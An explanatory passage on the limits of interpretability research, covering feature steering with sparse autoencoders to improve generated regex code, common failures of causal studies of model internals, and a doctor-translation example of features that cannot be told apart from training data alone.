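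Researchers have sometimes used access to a model's internals to fix its errors. Lee and colleagues describe a project, Sieve, that improved the code a language model wrote by strengthening internal features related to regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The project used a sparse autoencoder to find these features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

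Lee and colleagues identify three common problems with causal studies of a model's internals. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. In one case, researchers had linked a feature to refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but the link didn't hold in ordinary web text. When Lee and colleagues rated four families of interpretability methods for falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction, none clearly met all three standards.

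Their example of the third problem is a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. If a particular neuron is active whenever the system chooses the masculine form, it could be detecting either the profession or the person's gender. Relying on the profession would be a bias, while relying on gender would be correct grammar when the text gives the gender. No amount of data like the training set can show which one the neuron detects, even with full access to the neuron. A sentence about a male nurse could, because the neuron would be active only if it detects gender.
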